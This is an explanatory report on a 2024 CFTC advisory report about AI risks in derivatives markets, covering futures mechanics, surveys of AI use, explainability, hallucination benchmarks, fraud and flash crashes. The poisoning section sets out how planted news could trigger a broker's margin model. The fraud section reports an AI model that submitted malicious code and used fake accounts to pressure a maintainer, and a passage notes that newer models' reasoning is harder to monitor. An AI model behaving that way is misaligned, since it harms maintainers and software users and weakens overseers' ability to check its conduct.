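# AI risks in financial markets: the 2024 report of the CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee

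## The report and the uses of AI it describes

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is the United States agency that regulates derivatives markets. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, crude oil or an interest rate. In May 2024 a group of outside advisers, the CFTC Technology Advisory Committee, published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Financial Markets*, a report of about 65 pages on how the firms the agency supervises use or might use AI, what could go wrong, and what the agency should do. The first of its five recommendations is that the CFTC ask those firms what AI they use.

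### A futures trade

Suppose a farmer expects to harvest 5,000 bushels of wheat in July and wants to fix the price now. A miller who will need wheat in July wants the same. Each gives an order to a futures commission merchant, the legal term for a broker that takes customers' futures orders and holds their money. The brokers pass the orders to an exchange, which matches them at $6.00 a bushel. The farmer has now sold one futures contract and the miller has bought one. A clearinghouse then becomes the buyer to the farmer and the seller to the miller, so neither depends on the other's ability to pay.

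Both must post margin, say $2,000 each, in money or securities to cover possible losses. If the futures price drops to $5.80 the next day, the miller loses 20 cents on each of 5,000 bushels, or $1,000, and the farmer gains the same amount. The clearinghouse collects $1,000 from the miller's broker and pays it to the farmer's broker. The miller's broker takes the $1,000 out of her margin and asks her to replace it. If she doesn't, the broker can close her position. Setting the margin therefore involves forecasting how far the price might move. A margin that is too high makes trading needlessly expensive, but one that is too low leaves the broker or the clearinghouse short of money after a sharp move.

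The CFTC also oversees swaps, in which two parties exchange streams of payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a floating one. Swap dealers trade them with clients as a business, and data repositories keep the records. In the report, the "CFTC-registered entities", or registered firms for short, are these dealers and repositories along with exchanges, clearinghouses, brokers and managed funds.

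### The authors and the vote

The CFTC created the Technology Advisory Committee in 1999, and Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero revived it in September 2022. A subcommittee of 13 wrote the report. Its co-chairs were Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and Todd Smith, director of information systems at the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body. The computer scientists included Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, who studies algorithmic trading, and Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics. Other members included Cantrell Dumas of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation; Dan Awrey of Cornell Law School; Joe Saluzzi of the stockbroker Themis Trading; and Todd Conklin of the US Treasury. The rest worked in cybersecurity, venture capital, digital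 currencies and agricultural policy. Nobody on the subcommittee worked for a futures exchange, a clearinghouse or a swap dealer, which may partly explain the gaps in knowledge that the subcommittee admits.

Exchanges did have seats on the full committee, which took up the report on 2 May 2024. Nineteen members voted to adopt it and submit it to the Commission, and one, Sunil Cutinho, chief information officer of the exchange operator CME Group, abstained, according to the CFTC's *Minutes of the May 2, 2024, Meeting* (2024). Before the vote, Cutinho said the report confused him because it did not distinguish AI as a discipline from generative AI, the kind that produces new text, images or other content, according to the transcript, the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024). He also objected to separate governance for a technology that would soon be used in every part of business,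 when firms already had frameworks for managing risk. The same disagreement, over whether AI brings familiar risks or needs rules of its own, recurs throughout the report.

Justin Slaughter, a member who supported the report, reminded Cutinho that the vote was "nonbinding", and the CFTC (2024) noted in its press release that an advisory committee speaks only for itself.

### AI and responsible AI

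The report takes its definition of AI from a 2020 US statute, which describes a machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. It also quotes a looser definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which the objectives may be implicit and the outputs include content. Both definitions are broad, and the report counts techniques ranging from hand-written rules to generative AI as AI.

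Cutinho's complaint is only partly fair, because the report defines generative AI separately and briefly discusses its additional risks. But its list of uses doesn't separate generative AI from other kinds. Under the report's definitions, any count of AI users would include both a broker that has scored payments for fraud with a statistical model since 2005 and a fund that lets a language model write its trading code.

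The report cites IBM in describing "responsible AI" and names five properties. Fairness means that a system does not make discriminatory decisions. Robustness means that attackers cannot easily impair its performance. Transparency means that developers disclose how they designed and built the system and what tests they ran. Explainability means that the system can show what led to a given output, and privacy is the protection of users' personal information.

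A firm can have transparency without explainability, or the reverse. A supplier might publish every test it ran on a margin model, and the broker using that model might still be unable to tell a customer why her margin doubled. All five properties describe a single system, so none of them covers the case in which many firms run sound systems that all react to the same news in the same way. The report discusses that danger among the risks of trading.

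### Five groups of uses

The report's short history of statistical and learning methods in finance begins in the 1980s, when traders used standard deviations and Bayesian regressions, which estimate relations from past data, to generate buy and sell signals. Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, gained ground in the 2000s and early 2010s. It was used in risk models and in high-frequency trading, which is automated trading in thousandths or millionths of a second. More data, cheaper storage and faster computers made this practical. Banks used neural networks and credit card data to decide who qualified for credit. Uses in fraud detection and customer service followed, and by the mid-2010s automated advisers were helping people invest their savings.

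The latest stage is generative AI built on foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adapted by many firms to their own tasks. According to the report, much of its promise lies in text that firms have not yet analysed, but a firm has to establish where such text came from and get legal permission to use it.

The CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee sorts the uses of AI into five groups, of which trading and investment is the widest. It covers research, price prediction, asset selection and order execution. For example, if a fund wants to buy 2,000 crude oil contracts, a single large order would drive up the price. The fund's software therefore splits the order, and a model trained on past trading estimates when and where each piece will move the market least. The committee also foresees traders describing a strategy in ordinary language and having AI write or alter the algorithm,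 as well as algorithms that correct themselves with experience. It lists more risks for this group than for any other, including sudden crashes and models that fit past data too closely.

The second group is customer advice and service. AI can pick out likely clients, draft marketing material, answer questions and recommend products. A broker might use a chatbot to explain to the miller why she owes another $1,000, and a false answer could cause her to lose her position.

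In risk management, firms can use AI to set and monitor margin, adjust hedges (trades that offset a possible loss) and forecast how much cash and collateral they will need. The report also describes systems that read news and social media for signs of trouble at a bank or trading partner. A broker that keeps its customers' money at three banks could have a model scan thousands of articles a day and alert a risk manager when one of the banks appears to be in trouble.

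Regulatory compliance covers market surveillance, checking customers' identities, detecting money laundering, monitoring employees' messages and calculating required capital. One target of surveillance is traders who place large orders they intend to cancel, so that others will think demand is rising. A model can search order records for accounts that repeatedly cancel large orders just before anyone can trade against them. In October 2026 the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, discussed the agency's own work on such tools (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*).

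Back-office work is the least conspicuous group of uses. After a trade, staff verify it, reconcile their records with those of other firms and file reports. If the miller's broker has booked five contracts and the clearinghouse has booked one, software can find the mismatch and suggest which record is wrong. The report's table of risks lists vendor dependence, the reliance of many firms on a few AI suppliers, for this group and the other four.

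### How much of this registered firms do

The report attributes part of the difficulty of writing it to a "lack of direct knowledge" of the registered firms that use AI. Even when a firm discloses that it uses AI, it is not always clear whether the system is predictive or generative, or what the firm uses it for. According to the CFTC transcript, Turner Lee also told the full committee that her group had worked without much of a record, or much research, on the industry. CFTC staff had asked the public for comments on AI in the agency's markets only a few months earlier, in January 2024.

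The report describes the cases in its five groups as "actual and hypothetical" but does not separate the two. Nearly every entry in the appendix states what AI "can" do, and no entry names a firm that does it. Turner Lee presented the vagueness as deliberate, since it left room for the document to grow. Smith called the list "extremely partial". It is best read as an account of where AI could be used in a derivatives business, written by people who know the technology and the rules well.

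The report cites a 2023 survey by the accounting firm EY in which 99% of financial services leaders said their firms were deploying AI in some capacity. The survey covered leaders in financial services generally, a much broader group than registered firms, and "in some capacity" could mean a website chatbot or a trading model. The report presents this figure alongside a 2017 survey by Deloitte and a European industry association, in which 11% of respondents had not started any AI activities. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the drop from 11% to 1% is weak evidence of a trend. The Treasury had just completed a study based on 42 interviews in the financial sector, however, and Conklin told the meeting that institutions were wary of adopting generative AI, according to the CFTC minutes.

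The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the world association of market regulators, provided better evidence the following year. Its consultation report *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), by a working group that included CFTC staff, draws on two 2024 surveys about current uses of AI and uses expected soon. Thirty regulators and self-regulatory bodies answered the first survey, and the second received 184 responses from the industry.

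| Use of AI | Regulators and self-regulatory bodies that observed it | Industry respondents that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication with clients | 66.7% | 23.4% (chatbot assistance) |
| Algorithmic trading | 63.3% | 7.6% (with high-frequency trading and market making) |
| Automated advice | 60.0% (with asset management) | 6.5% |
| Surveillance and fraud detection | 53.3% | 22.8% (all regulatory technology) |
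| Internal productivity | 50.0% | 30.4% |
| Transaction processing | 40.0% | 20.7% |

The two columns measure different things, so their figures can differ widely, above all on algorithmic trading. Regulators could tick a box if they had seen a use anywhere in their market or thought one likely in the near future. The 63.3% therefore means that 19 of the 30 bodies knew of or expected some AI in algorithmic trading, not that 63.3% of firms used it. The industry column does give shares of firms, but the sample was unusual. More than half of the respondents were in Central or South America and another 15% in Africa, and only 23% had more than 1,000 employees. Large American trading firms are the most likely to use machine learning in their algorithms, and the industry figure of 7.6% probably understates their use by a wide margin.

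Overall, 49% of the industry respondents had adopted AI, far below EY's 99%. Most of those that disclosed their investment had spent less than $1 million. The most common use was help with internal work such as coding, drafting and summarising. IOSCO's wider research also found that firms were using generative AI for lower-risk internal tasks before using it with customers. Neither survey's list of possible answers included margin or collateral, so the surveys did not count the derivatives uses that most distinguish a clearinghouse or a futures broker from other financial firms.

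The closest account of AI's use in trading itself comes from practitioners. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that develops standards for wholesale markets, published *AI in Trading* in February 2026, drawing on discussions with its members. They most often described AI as an input to a larger system. For example, a firm that must buy a large quantity over a day may want to pay close to the day's average price, weighted by volume. An AI model forecasts prices and volumes, and conventional code uses the forecasts to split the order and send out the pieces. Some systems that choose the trading venue also use AI, and firms were already running many of these at scale before the recent advances. Other tools do not interact with the market at all, such as language software that turns a client's phone or chat request into a trade ticket.

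According to the FMSB, none of these systems is fully autonomous, and human traders can step in. As of February 2026, the FMSB did not believe generative AI was being used directly in trading. IOSCO's regulators had linked generative AI to algorithmic trading, but they mainly described the development of new algorithms and of systems that combine several kinds of data. The two accounts are compatible if language models help build trading systems, or supply them with signals from the news, but don't place orders.

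The FMSB's evidence is qualitative, and its members have an interest in showing regulators that their systems are under control. But their account is more specific than anything the CFTC's advisers had in 2024, and it suggests that the uses of AI in trading are more modest than the advisers' list might imply. The account may soon be out of date. The CFTC put "agentic finance", in which AI agents act for people or firms with little supervision, on the agenda of a forum set for 28 October 2026, as Bulusu (2026) reported in *CFTC to debate AI 'Super Intelligence,' agentic finance*. That same month, Selig asked the industry how to address the rise of AI in derivatives markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

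## Opaque models, bad data, fraud and cyberattacks

### Explaining a margin change

A broker that doubles a customer's margin should be able to say why. Suppose the miller's broker sets her margin at four times the average daily change in the value of her contract over the past month. If the margin goes from $2,000 to $4,000, the broker can tell her that the average change has gone from $500 to $1,000. A neural network might instead set the margin by combining hundreds of inputs, including prices and the tone of news articles, using millions of numerical weights learned in training. The broker's staff can read every weight and still be unable to explain why her margin doubled.

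The CFTC Technology Advisory Committee's example of poor explainability in risk management is a firm that has no logical rationale for adjusting its margin model, or for failing to adjust it. Failing to adjust can be the costlier mistake, and a supervisor will ask about it after a loss. Some firms that advise customers have a fiduciary duty, which means they are legally required to put the customer's interests first. If such a firm cannot reconstruct why its system recommended a product, it may be unable to prove that it met this duty. A firm that uses AI to screen payments for money laundering may also have no audit trail to show an inspector.

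A broker's staff can probe an opaque model by changing its inputs. Suppose the volatility of wheat and a news score both rose on the day the margin doubled from $2,000 to $4,000. If staff restore only the old volatility figure, the margin falls by $600. If they restore only the old news score, it falls by $900. Restoring both lowers it by the full $2,000, which is $500 more than the two separate drops combined. The model adds that $500 when either input rises, so it remains until staff restore both, and there is no single correct way to divide it between the two inputs. With hundreds of inputs, the broker can at best estimate how much each one contributed.

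The committee quotes the 2023 annual report of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators. The council warned that users of some generative AI models may not know which sources an output draws on or how the model weighted them, and that a financial firm may not fully understand or control the data. For example, a broker might be unable to tell whether a chatbot's advice on margin came from an exchange's rulebook or an anonymous forum post.

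In May 2024, Treasury officials told the committee that the financial sector needed more research on explaining black-box systems such as generative AI, according to slides in the CFTC's *AI Day* (2024). Some leading researchers have since lowered their aims. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had long tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. A Google DeepMind team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems by December 2025, as Smith described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

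Some tools partly show how a model works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented an improved method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Anthropic also runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Such tools need access to the model's internals, which a broker renting a closed model usually lacks.

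If the broker asks the language model to explain its answer, the explanation may leave out what drove that answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

All of this evidence concerns large language models, and a margin model doesn't have to be one. A broker can use a formula with five inputs and accept a slightly worse forecast. Using an opaque margin model is therefore largely a choice, whereas a firm that wants a chatbot to advise its customers cannot currently avoid opacity.

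### Overfitting and gaps in the data

A model can overfit data that contain no errors, although the committee treats overfitting as a problem with data. Suppose a fund tests 1,024 worthless trading rules on ten days of wheat prices, and each rule has an even chance of guessing correctly whether the price will rise or fall each day. Each rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right on all ten days, so the fund should expect to find about one perfect rule. That rule will still have only an even chance of being right on the eleventh day. A machine-learning model with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit far more patterns than these rules can, and most patterns in past prices arose by chance.

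The usual defence against overfitting is to hold back some of the data and test the model on it. This works less well if a fund keeps adjusting the model until it passes, because the held-back data then becomes training data. The committee notes that prices alone are noisy and that researchers have improved their predictions by adding economic news, social media and weather. Those sources can add real information, but they also give the model more accidental patterns to fit.

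Training data can also be accurate but unlike the data the model is used on. The committee gives the example of facial recognition systems, which make more errors on other faces when trained mostly on white faces, and more errors on non-Asian faces when trained mostly on Asian ones. A margin model trained on five calm years has the same weakness, because its training data include hardly any of the kind of days when margin matters most. The committee cites Deloitte's advice to check data automatically for missing values and outliers. Such a check would catch a wheat price of $60 that should have been $6, but a careless one would also discard data from a real crash.

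Another danger is that a system fills gaps in its records with synthetic data, which a program generates. Suppose a thinly traded wheat contract closes at $6.00 on Monday, doesn't trade for three days and closes at $5.60 on Friday. A program fills the gap with a straight line, so the record shows four daily falls of 10 cents. On 5,000 bushels, each fall costs the buyer $500. If the market would really have dropped 40 cents in one day, the loss that day would have been $2,000, enough to use up the miller's entire margin. A model trained on the smoothed record will set margins too low, and nothing in the record will look wrong.

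The committee names no registered firm that lost money in any of these ways. Still, overfitting and unrepresentative data are the best-founded of its concerns about data, because both arise from how statistical models learn and can occur without an attacker or a new kind of AI.

### A planted news story

Data poisoning requires an attacker. The committee suggests that someone might publish false news stories to influence the AI systems that firms use to monitor their trading partners, which might not be able to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. It doesn't explain how this would lead to a loss, but the steps are easy to infer.

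A grain company has bought 200 wheat contracts through a broker and posted $2,000 of margin on each, or $400,000 in all. An attacker sells wheat futures, then publishes a false story on a dozen websites saying that the company has missed a loan payment. The broker's news-monitoring model counts the dozen copies as separate confirmations and raises the company's risk score from 2 to 8 out of 10. Under the broker's rules, a score of 8 raises the required margin by half, so the broker automatically requires another $200,000 within the hour. The company cannot raise the cash that quickly, so the broker closes its position by selling all 200 contracts. If the sale pushes the price down, the attacker buys back the futures at a profit.

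Every component worked as its designers intended. The simplest protection is requiring someone to phone the company before the demand goes out, although this delays the demand when the bad news is true.

The committee uses "poisoning" mainly for false data given to a model already in use, as in this example. Attackers can also plant false data in a model's training data. After a false story, the broker can delete the articles and the score will recover, but a model trained on false data will keep making the mistake until someone retrains it. The Treasury officials also listed data poisoning among the threats to AI systems, but neither they nor the committee described a case in a derivatives market.

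### Bias and customers' data

The committee's example of bias is an AI system that consistently calculates higher margins for minority-owned counterparties. This can happen even if the model has no data on who owns a firm. If banks have lent less to minority-owned firms in the past, those firms may have shorter credit records and smaller cash reserves, and a model that associates these with risk will set higher margins for them. The higher margin reflects a real risk if the firms do default more often, so whether it is unfair depends largely on their default rate. A broker could test for bias by comparing margins with later losses, but it would need to know who owns its customers' businesses.

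There is less room for bias in futures than in lending, because a clearinghouse generally sets the same minimum margin for a given position, whoever holds it. But brokers can ask particular customers for more, and swap dealers negotiate terms client by client. Bias in these decisions is plausible, but the committee offers no data on them and no evidence that it has happened. Its evidence on bias comes from facial recognition and consumer lending, and it says only that "some aspects" of the approach to demographic bias could apply to trading data.

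The committee also briefly mentions that an AI system could become biased towards the interests of a firm's business unit. This may be the more pressing worry for derivatives. Low margins attract customers, so a sales department has a reason to favour the model that sets the lowest margins.

The committee warns that AI systems may process customers' sensitive personal information or collect data without regard to privacy law. For example, a clerk might paste a customer's account statement into an outside chatbot for a summary, and the chatbot's supplier might keep a copy. A model fine-tuned on customers' messages could also repeat one customer's details to another. The committee adds that technology companies may have created "backdoors" around the normal reporting of compliance information, but gives no example.

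### Hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, a model that admits it isn't certain has declined to answer, and an answer of "28.0" is a hallucination.

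A broker's customers will ask when their margin is due. If a chatbot makes up a deadline of 5 p.m. when the real one is noon, a customer may lose her position that afternoon, and the broker may be liable. The committee cites a case in which a chatbot misinformed an Air Canada customer about a discount. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

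The test by Jackson and colleagues at the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The table gives the rates for six leading models in late 2026.

| Model | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 4% |
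| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 59% |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

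A hallucination rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were false. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5 of every 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a hallucination rate of 50% and scored 48 on the test's combined index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Those figures imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude therefore answered more questions correctly than Gemini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. An analyst who checks every answer might prefer Claude, but a broker whose customers will act on the answers should probably choose Gemini.

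The test has 3,000 questions and allows no tools, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains. A broker would normally give its chatbot the exchange's rules and the customer's account record, which should reduce errors. The rates therefore show what a model tends to do when it lacks the fact it needs, but they can't predict how often a broker's chatbot would mislead someone. They also can't be compared directly with older results, such as the 81% that Jackson and colleagues found for GPT-5 in 2025, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since replaced and corrected many of the questions.

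The committee's warning still applies, since several of the best models of late 2026 guess on at least half of the questions they can't answer correctly. But the report doesn't mention that a firm can greatly reduce the risk by its choice of model, as the gap between models, from 4% to 59%, shows.

The report is also inconsistent about where hallucination matters. The main text lists it as a risk in customer service, risk management, compliance and back-office work, but the table of risks in the appendix omits it. For risk management, the table also leaves out explainability and bias, even though both margin examples in the main text belong in that category. For compliance, the main text names hallucination, bias, explainability, privacy and vendor dependence, but the table lists only vendor dependence. A compliance officer who read only the table would conclude that vendor dependence is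 the only risk of using AI to detect money laundering.

### Fraud and cyberattacks

Some frauds in the report don't require working AI. In January 2024 the CFTC warned the public about promoters, often on social media, who claimed that AI-assisted tools could produce huge returns. The term "AI" makes such promises easier to believe, but the trading robot being promoted may not exist, and the victim then loses money in the same way as an investor in any other fictitious fund.

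Deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images made with AI, change how fraud is committed. The committee cites one financial case, a $35 million bank heist in Hong Kong, but only in a footnote and without describing how the thieves did it. At a futures broker, an obvious target is the money that customers keep on deposit. A caller with a copy of the miller's voice could ask the broker to send her spare margin to a new bank account. A clerk who knew her voice would once have been some protection, but it is now safer to hang up and call the number on file. The Treasury officials also warned of synthetic identities, which mix real and invented details so that a customer who does not exist can pass a firm's checks.

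The same officials expected attackers to use AI to write malicious code, find software flaws faster and improve social engineering, which means tricking or pressuring people into helping an attack. Events in 2026 support this expectation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm, and the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Lindsey cites exploits against real people and systems as one reason for the Anthropic team's change of direction. Financial firms depend on software from many outside projects, so such an attack could reach a broker without anyone breaking into the broker's own network.

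AI can help with defence too. The committee describes systems that flag unusual transactions as they happen, predict new forms of attack from old ones, and help programmers write safer code. The flags are less useful when fraud is rare. Suppose a firm handles 100,000 transfers a day, of which 10 are fraudulent, and its model catches 90% of the frauds but wrongly flags 1% of honest transfers. Each day, staff would receive 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alerts, which a small team could check by phone.

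Improving a model that much usually takes more examples of fraud. A small futures broker may see only a handful in a year, too few to train its own model. The Treasury officials told the committee that large institutions have far more historical data for this purpose, that small ones rely heavily on vendors' data, and that firms wanted to share more information.

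## Market instability, shared models and learned manipulation

### Knight Capital

Automated trading can spread a fault through the whole market before anyone reacts, whereas a bad margin model or a false answer from a chatbot mostly hurts one firm and its customers. The CFTC Technology Advisory Committee gives the example of Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, Knight's software traded shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The software was a router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, and the committee acknowledges that it was not AI.

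The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, set out the causes in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. A technician copied it to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a marker that switched on this old code. The old code had once stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest, so the eighth server kept sending orders.

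The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of them and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. In 37 stocks, Knight did more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. The committee's figure of about $7 billion in mistaken orders is close to the $6.65 billion total of these positions, though the orders themselves must have come to more. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

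The committee writes that Knight might still exist if it had supervised its systems better and had people in place to reject the strange trades. The SEC's findings support the point about supervision much better than the point about people, because people were watching. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limit and couldn't stop orders. When the technology team tried to fix the problem, it removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made them fail too.

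Knight's unwanted position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop at the account's limit would have ended the episode almost immediately.

### People and automatic stops

The committee doesn't settle how people should oversee high-frequency trading. It says that ideally, best practice for all such trading would be to have a human in the loop, who takes an active part in each decision, but it also says this may be impossible because the algorithms trade too fast. It warns that overseers get tired or bored, and that they may block good trades they don't understand.

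Its one concrete proposal partly resolves the conflict. A trading system would alert a supervisor when it reached a threshold, and could continue only if the supervisor overrode the limit. The system would stop itself, which has to happen fast, and a person would decide whether to restart it. Knight made about 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have approved each one, but someone could have taken ten minutes to decide whether to switch the router back on. But the supervisor plays no part in trades below the threshold, so the proposal is closer to what the committee calls "human-on-the-loop", in which a person oversees a system without taking part in its decisions.

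The threshold is hard to set. A limit of 500 contracts might suit a quiet day, but on a busy day it might stop a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell, from trading. If several market makers hit their limits in the same minute, sellers may find no one to trade with.

Exchanges can also use a circuit breaker, a rule that halts all trading in a market after a large price move. Suppose wheat trades at $6.00 and many traders have left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a chosen level. A large sale pushes the price to $5.90 and triggers some of these orders. Those sales push it to $5.80, which triggers more, and within seconds wheat is at $5.40, although nothing about the harvest has changed. Buyers notice the low price, and ten minutes later it is back at $5.95. At the bottom of this flash crash, the miller has lost $3,000 on her contract,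 more than her $2,000 margin. If her broker sold at $5.40, she doesn't get the position back. A five-minute halt at $5.80 would have given buyers time to arrive.

The committee discusses circuit breakers only in its appendix, where it warns that firms can suffer losses in disorderly markets if exchanges or brokers fail to install suitable ones. Circuit breakers can't replace limits on each firm's orders, because they respond to prices, and in a busy market a firm can build up a ruinous position without moving the price much. If trading resumes after a halt with the same models using the same data, the selling may resume as well. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, calls flash crashes among such agents "mechanistically plausible".

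### When firms trade alike

Knight's failure began in one firm, but the committee also worries about procyclicality, in which many firms' systems work as intended and together amplify a market move.

Suppose 20 firms trade wheat futures, and each firm's net order in an hour has a standard deviation of 100 contracts, so it typically buys or sells roughly that many. If the firms decide independently, many of their orders cancel out. The variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is 20 × 100², or 200,000, so the standard deviation is about 447 contracts. If the correlation between any two firms' orders is instead 0.8, the variance increases by 20 × 19 × 0.8 × 100², or 3,040,000, to 3,240,000, and the standard deviation rises to 1,800 contracts. The market then has to absorb swings about four times as large, even though no firm trades more than before.

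When firms' orders are highly correlated, adding more firms does little to reduce the variation in their average order. With independent firms, the standard deviation of the average order falls from 22 contracts for 20 firms to 10 for 100. At a correlation of 0.8, it stays above about 89 contracts no matter how many firms there are.

Correlated orders become procyclical when they follow the price. If wheat drops 20 cents, 20 brokers' margin models might all double their margins, which is a sensible way for each broker to protect itself. The brokers then sell the positions of customers who can't pay. These sales push the price down further, and the models raise margins again in response. Simple formulas based on past price changes can produce the same loop, so AI makes it worse only if it makes firms react faster or more alike.

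Firms can act alike because they use similar models or similar data. For example, two funds that train the same kind of model on separate records may both sell when prices become volatile, while funds with quite different models may both sell because those models process the same planted story. A shared supplier can produce either result, and also creates a separate risk that all its customers may have to stop at once.

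Suppose 12 of the 20 firms rent their price forecasts from one AI company, and its data centre fails at 10 a.m. Those firms can't price their offers safely, so they withdraw them. A sale of 500 contracts that would have moved the price by 2 cents now moves it by 8. This triggers margin calls at brokers that never used the AI company. Some of the 12 firms also can't check what they owe, because their margin software ran on the same service.

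A firm could keep a second supplier or a simple formula in reserve, but the second supplier may depend on the same data centre as the first. The committee says that registered firms often have less bargaining power than the technology companies they buy from, and may struggle to learn what data a model uses or keeps. These companies may also be outside the CFTC's jurisdiction.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, also warned in 2024 that widespread use of AI could make firms' models more alike and their trading more correlated (cited in Hansen and Lee 2025, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*). In slides of the same title, Hansen and Lee (2026) also cite the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which in 2025 connected correlated trading with market concentration. These warnings describe how problems could arise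 rather than cases in which they did, and the Technology Advisory Committee's report likewise describes no outage at an AI supplier that disrupted a derivatives market.

### Evidence from simulated traders

Hansen and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested whether language models herd, which they defined narrowly as ignoring private information to follow the market. They copied an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran in 2009 with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the professionals with four language models, two from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Amazon. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader sees the earlier trades and says what they would do after a good private signal and after a bad one. The signals are right 70% of the time. A computer then picks one trader to act and updates the price.

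In one version, a trader does best by always following the signal. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In a second version, the price responds too slowly to trades, so following the crowd, or herding, is sometimes profitable. In some runs of this version, Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was profitable.

| Second version, share of decisions | Professionals | Language models | Language models with instructions |
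|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal, good or bad | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Herding would have paid | 39.5% | 36.6% | 81.5% |

The models avoided herding partly by mistake. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated that the asset was worth 30 after a bad signal, so it would sell. But it had ignored the earlier trades. Including them made the asset worth 83 even after a bad signal, so the model should have bought. A fund using such a model would want to correct this error, but the results from the instructed models show that correcting it brings herding back.

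The experiment also leaves out the situation that worries the committee most, in which many funds share both a model and information. Its traders receive separate signals, whereas real funds read much of the same news. If 20 funds give one model the same good signal, all 20 buy, but none has herded by Hansen and Lee's definition. Hansen and Lee state that they leave the effects of shared models to other research.

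In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models into a trading game known for producing bubbles and crashes among people. The models traded more consistently than people and did not reliably produce large bubbles. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) reports that some of the markets consisted of 20 identical copies of one model. The copies' agreement did little harm in this game because they knew the dividends and interest rates and could calculate the asset's value. If they had all started from the same wrong figure, they would have made the same error.

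Researchers can test that case in a simulated market by changing what the traders know. Hansen and Lee report that Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market of language-model traders in 2025 and proposed it for such experiments. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared good and bad shared information directly. In its simulated market, an asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 and later drops to 90. Language models trade alongside traders who buy and sell at random. When the models had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as the models' share of the market grew.

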